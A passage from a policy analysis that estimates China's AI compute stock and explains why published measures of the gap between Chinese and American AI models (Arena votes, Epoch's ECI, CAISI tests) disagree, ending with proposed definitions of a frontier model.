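Huang's remark is easier to defend if he meant engineering skill. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 chips through its fastest network, whereas Nvidia's current one links 72, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best. Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, has announced clusters of more than 520,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD*. But one such cluster would use a third of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. McGuire replies that the number of chips in a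 system doesn't matter if Huawei can make only a few systems.

### The stock inside China

Zakaria's estimate of the stock adds up every route by which Chinese companies could have obtained chips.

| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
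| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The first three rows come to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. Zakaria is most confident in the estimate of legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and disclose a good deal about their Chinese sales in their filings. He used company reports for Chinese chips, but he is less sure how to convert those chips into H100e. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and the rest comes from companies such as Alibaba and Cambricon.

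Epoch AI's figures imply a similar total of about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, with more smuggled chips and fewer legal or Chinese-made ones. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a possible official figure in a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). That would equal 1.6 million H100s if officials were counting 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they were counting 8-bit ones.

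Counting only the data centres that outsiders can identify gives a lower estimate. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on verified clusters and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because the data cover only some sites and China discloses little about its infrastructure.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria used this estimate for 2024 and made his own for 2025. While he was working on it, prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and his median estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

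Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averages two methods. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e in known allegations and works out how much investigators have missed. In simplified form,

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the 300,000 reached China and investigators had detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they had detected a tenth, and about 190,000 if they had detected 80 percent. Epoch AI considers any detection rate from 10 to 80 percent plausible, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody can observe. The other method multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many each one sells.

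Epoch AI's median is higher than Zakaria's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were fast new Blackwells. The estimates support each other less than they seem to, since Zakaria's 2024 figure comes from CNAS and Epoch AI based its dealer method on CNAS's model.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may be the ones in the indictments, so adding this amount to the known cases could count them twice. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched procurement records for purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes and found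 only 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

### Licensed chips that may not have arrived

The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 879,000 chips licensed by the end of May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, each of which counts as at least one H100e. If all the licensed chips had arrived, they would have increased the stock inside China by about half and matched Huawei's likely output for 2026.

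Most of the chips cleared for export to China apparently haven't arrived. The committee's records list several of the largest orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One of CNA's sources said that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

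Nvidia's accounts are consistent with small deliveries. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and less in the quarter before. If all of that revenue had come from the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have sold for $4,000. Unofficial dealers in China charge about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, or more than $110,000 a chip. Nvidia therefore can't have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China.

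Washington has approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips to China, but China has received hardly any of them, so a senator counting approvals and an Nvidia executive counting deliveries could give very different figures and both be right. Neither figure includes less powerful chips that don't need this approval. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. If each were as fast as an H20, together they would have the computing power of about 450,000 H100s.

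### Chips rented abroad

Zakaria calls the amount of computing power China rents abroad "the mother of all uncertainties". He started with known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. He then scaled the total up to allow for undiscovered projects, which gave a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wider range, with a lower bound of 670,000 and an upper bound of about 9 million. It starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that major American cloud companies hold, allows for what American laboratories rent, and estimates how much of the rest China could be using.

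The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule on remote access to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 for a chip a little over twice as fast as an H100, $44 billion would buy about 2.5 million H100e. This estimate is rough because some of the money pays for other equipment and the data centres also serve customers outside China. But it suggests that Chinese companies might have gained more compute by renting in one year than they now have at home.

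Zakaria doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader disputed this and seems to be right. The chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, so a developer in Beijing could start a run in Johor and collect the finished model months later. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

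A chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Malaysia is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. National totals therefore depend on which of these criteria the analyst uses.

### One tenth or one hundredth

Patel put China's compute at a tenth of America's, and Huang's figure implies a hundredth.

| Comparison | China's share of the American amount |
|---|---|
| AI compute installed in each country since 2022 | About 1/7 |
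| Huawei's Horinger data centre and SpaceX's Colossus 2 | About 1/14 |
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's, 2026 | About 1/26 |
| The same, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM | About 1/200 |
| The same, forecast for 2028 | About 1/100 |

The first row comes from customs and production data, from which Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Patel's figure of a tenth therefore describes the installed stock fairly, but it is too low if rented chips count as Chinese. Chip companies had sold 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If 72 percent of those are in the United States, Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e would be about a fifth of the American stock.

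Huang's figure of one hundredth can't be right for China's total stock of computing power. A hundredth of the American total would be about 140,000 H100 equivalents, and China's legal imports alone are three times that. Huang's figure is close to what Huawei might produce in 2028 without foreign memory, so someone could reasonably cite it to describe how dependent China is on imports, but not how much compute China has.

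Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. In 2026 Nvidia alone should add more than the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the United States gets 72 percent of Nvidia's output and China gets only what Huawei makes, America would have about 31 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 and China about 2.8 million, or one eleventh as many. China's stock would have grown by nearly half but fallen relative to America's.

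### How many chips one training run needs

At 40 percent of its top speed with 16-bit numbers, an H100 completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A 90-day run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, and a run at the European threshold of 10^25 needs about 3,200. Zakaria thinks 1.8 million H100e are inside China, and 32,000 is less than 2 percent of that. If Chinese laboratories could gather all of those chips and run them at the same 40 percent, they could do 56 runs of 10^26 operations at once. The 96,000 chips that Mythos may have needed would be about 5 percent of the stock.

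No laboratory has the whole national stock, so the size of individual clusters matters too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. In theory, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 36 days, or in 72 days if its chips worked at half the efficiency of Nvidia's. A company with only the 10,000 H200s that some companies reportedly received would need more than nine months for the same run, but could complete a run of 10^25 operations in one month.

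The type of chip also matters, because a laboratory can have enough total computing power for a training run and still be unable to complete it. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, equal to about 80,000 H100e, at another site in Inner Mongolia, but it currently intends to use them only for inference, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI says DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

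Even so, Huang's threshold claim is probably true of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, since at least a few Chinese companies could gather 32,000 suitable chips at home or abroad. It is much less likely to be true of a run that uses as much compute as the largest American sites can provide. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100e, about two-thirds of the stock inside China, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Better training methods make the claim more likely to hold because they reduce the number of chips needed. If compute needs keep falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 5,400 in a year.

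Research and serving customers take far more compute than a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e in 2025 and split it about evenly between research and inference. The research half, which includes training, was about 850,000 H100e, or 26 times what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. The other half served about a billion users, or roughly 1,200 per H100e. At that rate, a Chinese company would need 8,500 H100e to serve ten million people and 85,000 to serve a hundred million. A company would need almost all the AI compute in China to match everything OpenAI did in 2025.

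This is why Patel's marginal claim can also be true. China can already train a model with 10^26 operations, and receiving all the chips that Washington had licensed by May would not change that. But the chips would let its companies serve about a billion more people at OpenAI's 2025 rate, or double the research that a laboratory of OpenAI's size can do. McGuire calculates that a larger sale, of three million H200s in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

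Chinese companies behave as if more chips would help them. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and got permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, and unofficial prices for H200 servers tripled in the year to October. But there is some evidence against a general shortage. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) mentions press reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be unused, partly because state-owned companies had built data centres and run them badly. Companies could still need more chips if the idle ones are slow, scattered or hard to program, but then a large share of the 1.8 million H100e would be of little use to a leading laboratory.

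### What outsiders can't see

Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the chips inside. Epoch AI looked for working fans on the cooling towers at Horinger, estimated how much power they could cool, and combined this with company statements to work out the number of chips. This method is sensible for a large site whose owner is known, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, answering customers or sitting idle, and it can't find a few hundred smuggled servers in an ordinary building.

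The national estimates also don't account for chips that have stopped working. Zakaria doesn't subtract burned-out chips, even though Nvidia won't service smuggled ones. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown by laboratory either, so each laboratory's computing power, the figure that matters most for a single training run, is among the least certain.

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino reached the same total as Zakaria, about 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much compute China would need for the work its AI industry does. They didn't compare numbers until both had finished. But in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino says his method involves a lot of guesswork and that they may both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Zakaria's range alone is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so such close agreement is partly luck.

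Cloud companies could remove much of the uncertainty about rented chips, because they know who pays them. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would tell him. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required them to identify their foreign customers. Zakaria thinks the government needs a similar rule, if only to find out how well its existing controls work.

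## Measurements of how far China's models trail

In spring 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. On May 1, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put China about eight months behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months.

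All three figures can be right because they measure different things. Stanford's is based on how often people preferred one model's answers to another's. The other two are based on when American and Chinese models reached the same level on difficult tests.

### What a 2.7 percent lead means

The Stanford figure is based on Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models' ratings differ by d points, the higher-rated model should win this share of the votes between them:

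1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The best Chinese model had about 1,464 points and the best American model had 39 more. Under the rating formula, the American model would win about 56 percent of the votes between the two.

Arena's ratings have no true zero, so expressing the 39-point lead as 2.7 percent of 1,464 is meaningless. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the formula would predict exactly the same votes, but the lead would become 8.4 percent of 464. Calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C is the same mistake, because those temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

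The 56 percent win rate is compatible with a large difference in ability. Suppose the American and Chinese models answer 88 percent of users' questions equally well, so voters split evenly on those, and only the American model can answer the other 12 percent. The American model would then win 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 = 56 percent of the votes. A laboratory using the models for research would see a big difference between them, even though a user who never asks hard questions would see none.

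CAISI's scores convert to odds in the same way, but the odds are those of solving a task. In May it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, a score of 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving any given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time.

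Other published percentages are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3 percent. Yet by late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Those scores are 28 percent apart. New American models account for part of the difference between 3 and 28 percent, but percentages from different indexes can't be compared. Near the top of a scale, a small gap in scores can also mean a large difference in error rates. On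 one set of science questions that CAISI used, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4 percent, so DeepSeek's model made about twice as many mistakes.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

A lag in months avoids the problem of the missing zero, but it needs a scale on which to decide that two models are equally good. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

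expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. If a benchmark's difficulty is 2.5 and its α is 2, the formula predicts scores of 14 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5.

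A computer estimates all these numbers together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that GPT-5 scores 150 on the public index, whose zero point is arbitrary, like Arena's.

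The method's biggest simplification is to treat capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly accurate. For example, Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a well-known coding benchmark, and worse than it predicts on a test that involves interpreting images. A Chinese model could similarly be level with American ones at some tasks and a year behind at others, with an index score somewhere in between.

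By this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and China's lag has varied from 4 to 14 months. Speakers can therefore cite accurate figures from the index to support claims of either a small gap or a large one.

Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. People easily mistake this for an update of the figure above, but it compares open models with closed ones, and not all Chinese models are open or all American ones closed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model. The two comparisons currently involve mostly the same models because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a good American open-weight model could shrink the open-weight lag without any change in China. The four-month and 8-point averages are also hard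 to reconcile, since Epoch AI compares 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. One possible explanation is that Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

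### The US government's tests

CAISI runs its own tests instead of collecting other people's results. For its May report, it used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its scoring method resembles Epoch AI's but is simpler. It assigns a difficulty to each task, uses no slopes, and gives the five subjects equal weight.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
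|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Not fully | 79% | No result | 46% |

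DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions, so DeepSeek reported at least that score accurately. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results.

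The table is only weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points at fixing bugs, which is a public test, and by 34 points on PortBench, which isn't. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, trailed by almost the same margins, 8 points and 37. PortBench may simply be better at separating good models from excellent ones. Unpublished tests are still valuable because nobody can train on the questions.

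CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), finds that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Those gaps look smaller than the earlier eight months, but the report lists no test of abstract reasoning, which had been one of DeepSeek's weak subjects. CAISI again used PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 80 percent.

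CAISI's July report uses yet another definition of "frontier" to draw its trend lines. It counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than any earlier model from the same country. By that definition, China would always have frontier models, however far they trailed those of other countries.

Some caution about CAISI is reasonable because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and contrasts its finding of a widening gap with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. But CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and it has published results favorable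 to China, including on cost.

The gap can also widen in points while staying constant in months. Suppose American and Chinese models both gain one point a month and China is seven months behind, a gap of 7 points. If American models start gaining two points a month and Chinese models do the same seven months later, the gap grows to 14 points, but China is still seven months behind. People debating whether the gap is growing therefore need to say which unit they are using.

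CAISI's latest published test of a Chinese model appears to be one it ran with the UK's institute on Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released in July and updated in August, covers only hacking. On 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, Kimi K3 was never able to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had almost matched Mythos Preview at attacking the same engine, so results like these go out of date quickly.

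In these hacking tests, the evaluators switched off some of the American models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. Members of the public get more refusals from the same models. Kimi K3 didn't refuse to attempt the attacks, so the practical gap for an ordinary criminal is smaller than the gap in scores.

### One lag computed three ways

Even when analysts agree on an index, the lag they measure depends on a choice they seldom mention when they publish figures. The table lists the release dates and ECI scores of five leading American models, using Epoch AI's data. It leaves out the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models.

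| American model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 153.72 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 156.63 |

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.60. No American model in the table has the same score, so an analyst could say it lags by 5.0 months, using the next American model above it (Gemini 3 Pro), or by 8.4 months, using the next one below (GPT-5).

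The third way is to fit a straight line through all five American scores. Least squares, the usual method, gives

score ≈ 149.9 + 1.0 × months since GPT-5's release.

The line reaches 151.6 about 1.7 months after GPT-5's release, in late September 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5, so the lag is 8.4 − 1.7 = 6.7 months.

The five-month figure measures how long the public had been able to use an American model at least as good as Kimi K2.6. The 8.4-month figure overstates that time because GPT-5 was weaker than Kimi K2.6. The trend reduces the effect of release timing, but it assumes steady progress between releases and shifts when an analyst adds or removes a model. The same scores could therefore be used to show that China was close, by choosing the first method, or far behind, by choosing the second.

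The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of every model in the table. The ranking is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the ranges for other recent models extend upwards in a similar way, which suggests that the models share much of the error.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used the same three methods on Kimi K3, the day after its release in July. On a preliminary ECI score, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the next American model above it and 5.3 months behind the next one below, while the two countries' trend lines were 6.1 months apart. On Artificial Analysis's index, the same three figures were 1.2, 1.6 and 2.9 months. The choice of index therefore mattered more than the choice of method. scaling01 prefers the ECI because 58 percent of the other index's weight went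 to agent tasks and short coding problems, which makes it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

All these lags are measured backwards, to when American models were as good as China's are now. Patel's worry about China getting a model like Mythos depends on the forward lag, which is the time until China's models are as good as America's are now. The two lags are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate, but the forward lag is longer if the leader has just made a big jump. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI and that China's trend line would reach this score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. This forward lag is nearly twice the backward one. The forecast is about general ability, so it is consistent with GLM-5.3 almost matching Mythos Preview at one kind of hacking after only four months.

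### What the lags leave out

Release dates are a poor guide to when a laboratory could first build a model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the company announced it, and American companies have some stronger models that they don't release.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a month every month until the next one. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in Arena's ranking for designing web pages. It also ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Accurate descriptions of Kimi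 K3's position in July and in September could therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on very hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. American companies choose flattering benchmarks too, so the remedy is for an independent tester to choose the benchmarks in advance.

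Distillation is the hardest distortion to correct for. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in targeted campaigns, The Korea Times reported. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny this, according to Tom's Hardware.

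Distillation doesn't matter to an official worried about a Chinese model breaking into American networks, who only needs to know what the model can do. But it makes the lag a bad measure of how good China's laboratories would be on their own, or of how much chip controls hold them back. A laboratory that learns from a stronger model's answers can skip some of the experiments that produced that model, so a six-month lag could conceal a much larger difference in research. Distillation also explains how a follower can stay close for years without overtaking the leader, since it can't copy a model before getting access to it.

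Nobody has measured the size of this effect. scaling01 looked for a point when Chinese scores began to rise unusually fast, and found that they had been rising faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since some time between August and October 2025. A wave of distillation could explain this, but scaling01 admits that several other explanations also fit, including that catching up is easier than leading and that the index tests skills which are easy to train for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than expected from its other results. This is plausible, because a distilled model would learn most about whatever its makers asked the original model to do. But the same pattern would appear if the company simply cared more about web design than about hacking.

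### Price and adoption

None of these lags accounts for cost. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in cost and adoption as well as performance. By May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI compared the cost of completing a task, which is more useful than the advertised price per token because one model may need far more tokens than another. Per token, DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for input that wasn't already stored, but less for output.

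A cheap model that trails the frontier by eight months is good enough for many buyers. The House committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, freely customisable and close to the frontier in performance. It also found that much of this use is hard to track, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it privately.

Adoption looks different when measured by revenue or users. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calculates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. China could therefore be ahead in downloads of open models and far behind in revenue. Nobody can check Huang's claim that America is in danger of losing the world market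 without choosing between these measures and counting which chips the models run on.

### Forecasts of a wider gap

Several estimates from late 2026 put China about six months behind. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* says Chinese developers have been around six months behind for some time, but that this may soon change.

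The gap between Chinese and American models could widen because of the November rule on remote access. Tencent's president has said the company will train its models more slowly and delay updates, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot lack their other income and need new models to attract investors. Tom's Hardware reported on November 27 that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, partly because American companies have improved their defences against distillation. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, CNBC reported that the gap could widen through 2027. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that it "could persist for quite some time", though he thought China could match or beat America at making AI affordable.

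These are forecasts, and the rule is only a few weeks old. A model released in December will have done most of its training before the rule took effect, so the first clear evidence should come from models released in 2027. Even then, a three-month delay to one important Chinese model would be enough to widen the gap from six months to nine. Beijing could also reduce the rule's effect by admitting the H200s stored in Hong Kong, and middlemen might find data centres to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

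If the gap does widen, people will disagree about why. Washington tightened the chip rules at about the same time as American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and measuring the lag in months doesn't separate the two effects. Comparing companies that have large chip stockpiles, such as Alibaba, with those that don't would help. If both groups fell behind by the same amount, the defences against distillation would be the more likely cause.

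### Which measure answers which question

| Policy question | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind are Chinese models in general? | Backward lag on the ECI or CAISI's scale, stating the method | Hides differences between subjects |
| When will China have a model like Mythos? | Forward lag, for the particular ability | Requires a forecast |
| Could a Chinese model attack American networks? | Government hacking tests | Out of date within months |
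| What can anyone in the world download and run? | Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | Not a comparison of countries |
| Are chip controls slowing China down? | Change in the lag on a fixed set of tests | Distillation also affects it |
| Will customers choose Chinese models? | Users' votes, cost per task and actual use | Much use is invisible |

The Stanford figure is a reasonable guide to the last question if it is restated as a 56 percent share of votes. It is of very little use for judging ability in hacking or research. In spring 2026, it was misleading to call the gap in those areas "effectively closed."

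There is no agreed standard for how large a lead over China is large enough, so a measured lead can't be checked against one. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down the development of AI, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. Applying that limit requires a forward lag that counts unreleased models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None seemed to have a clear answer, although several wanted stricter controls so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that "every month counts" because America was only six to nine months ahead, but he didn't say how many months would be enough.

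## Working definitions for the debate

Qian's contacts in Washington couldn't say how large a lead over China would be enough, partly because nobody has agreed on how to measure the lead. The definitions proposed here would at least make the question answerable. They combine other people's published ideas in a new way, and no government or company has adopted them.

### Four tests for a definition

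A definition for this debate should meet four conditions. Both sides should be able to measure what it covers, or at least accept the same outsider's measurement. A developer or government should lose more than it gains by gaming that measurement. The definition should include a rule for updating its numbers, because a threshold that identified the best models in 2023 won't do so in 2027. It should also suit the decision it will be used to make. For example, a chip's speed is a good basis for a customs inspection but not for deciding whether American hospitals have time to repair their software.

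The tests for a definition can conflict. Evaluators can make a benchmark hard to game by keeping its questions secret, but then Chinese developers have to trust the evaluators' marking. Updating a definition every month keeps it accurate but leaves companies unable to plan around it.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Claims about China could expire in a similar way, such as "about six months behind on the ECI in December 2026, until the next major release". Senator Young asked for something similar when he told Semafor that the limits on chips should change over time.

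### Frontier model

A k-month frontier model is a general-purpose model that scores at least as high, on a named index and a named date, as the best model available k months earlier. In symbols, the model's score s must satisfy

s ≥ B(t − k),

where t is the date and B(t − k) is the highest score of any model released by k months before it. This is the definition Brundage and colleagues use, with their twelve months turned into a blank that each speaker has to fill in.

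Kimi K2.6 was a six-month frontier model on the ECI on the day Moonshot released it, but not a five-month one, because the higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro had come out five months and two days earlier. (This ignores OpenAI's expensive "Pro" versions, which a working rule would have to include or exclude.) Two people who disagree about whether China has reached the frontier can check whether they have just chosen different values of k.

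The definition uses scores instead of training compute because the link between the two keeps changing. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pre-training runs lead to better models, just as developers were turning to other methods. Pre-training has since begun to produce larger gains again. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A definition based on the finished model's capabilities would have needed no change in either period.

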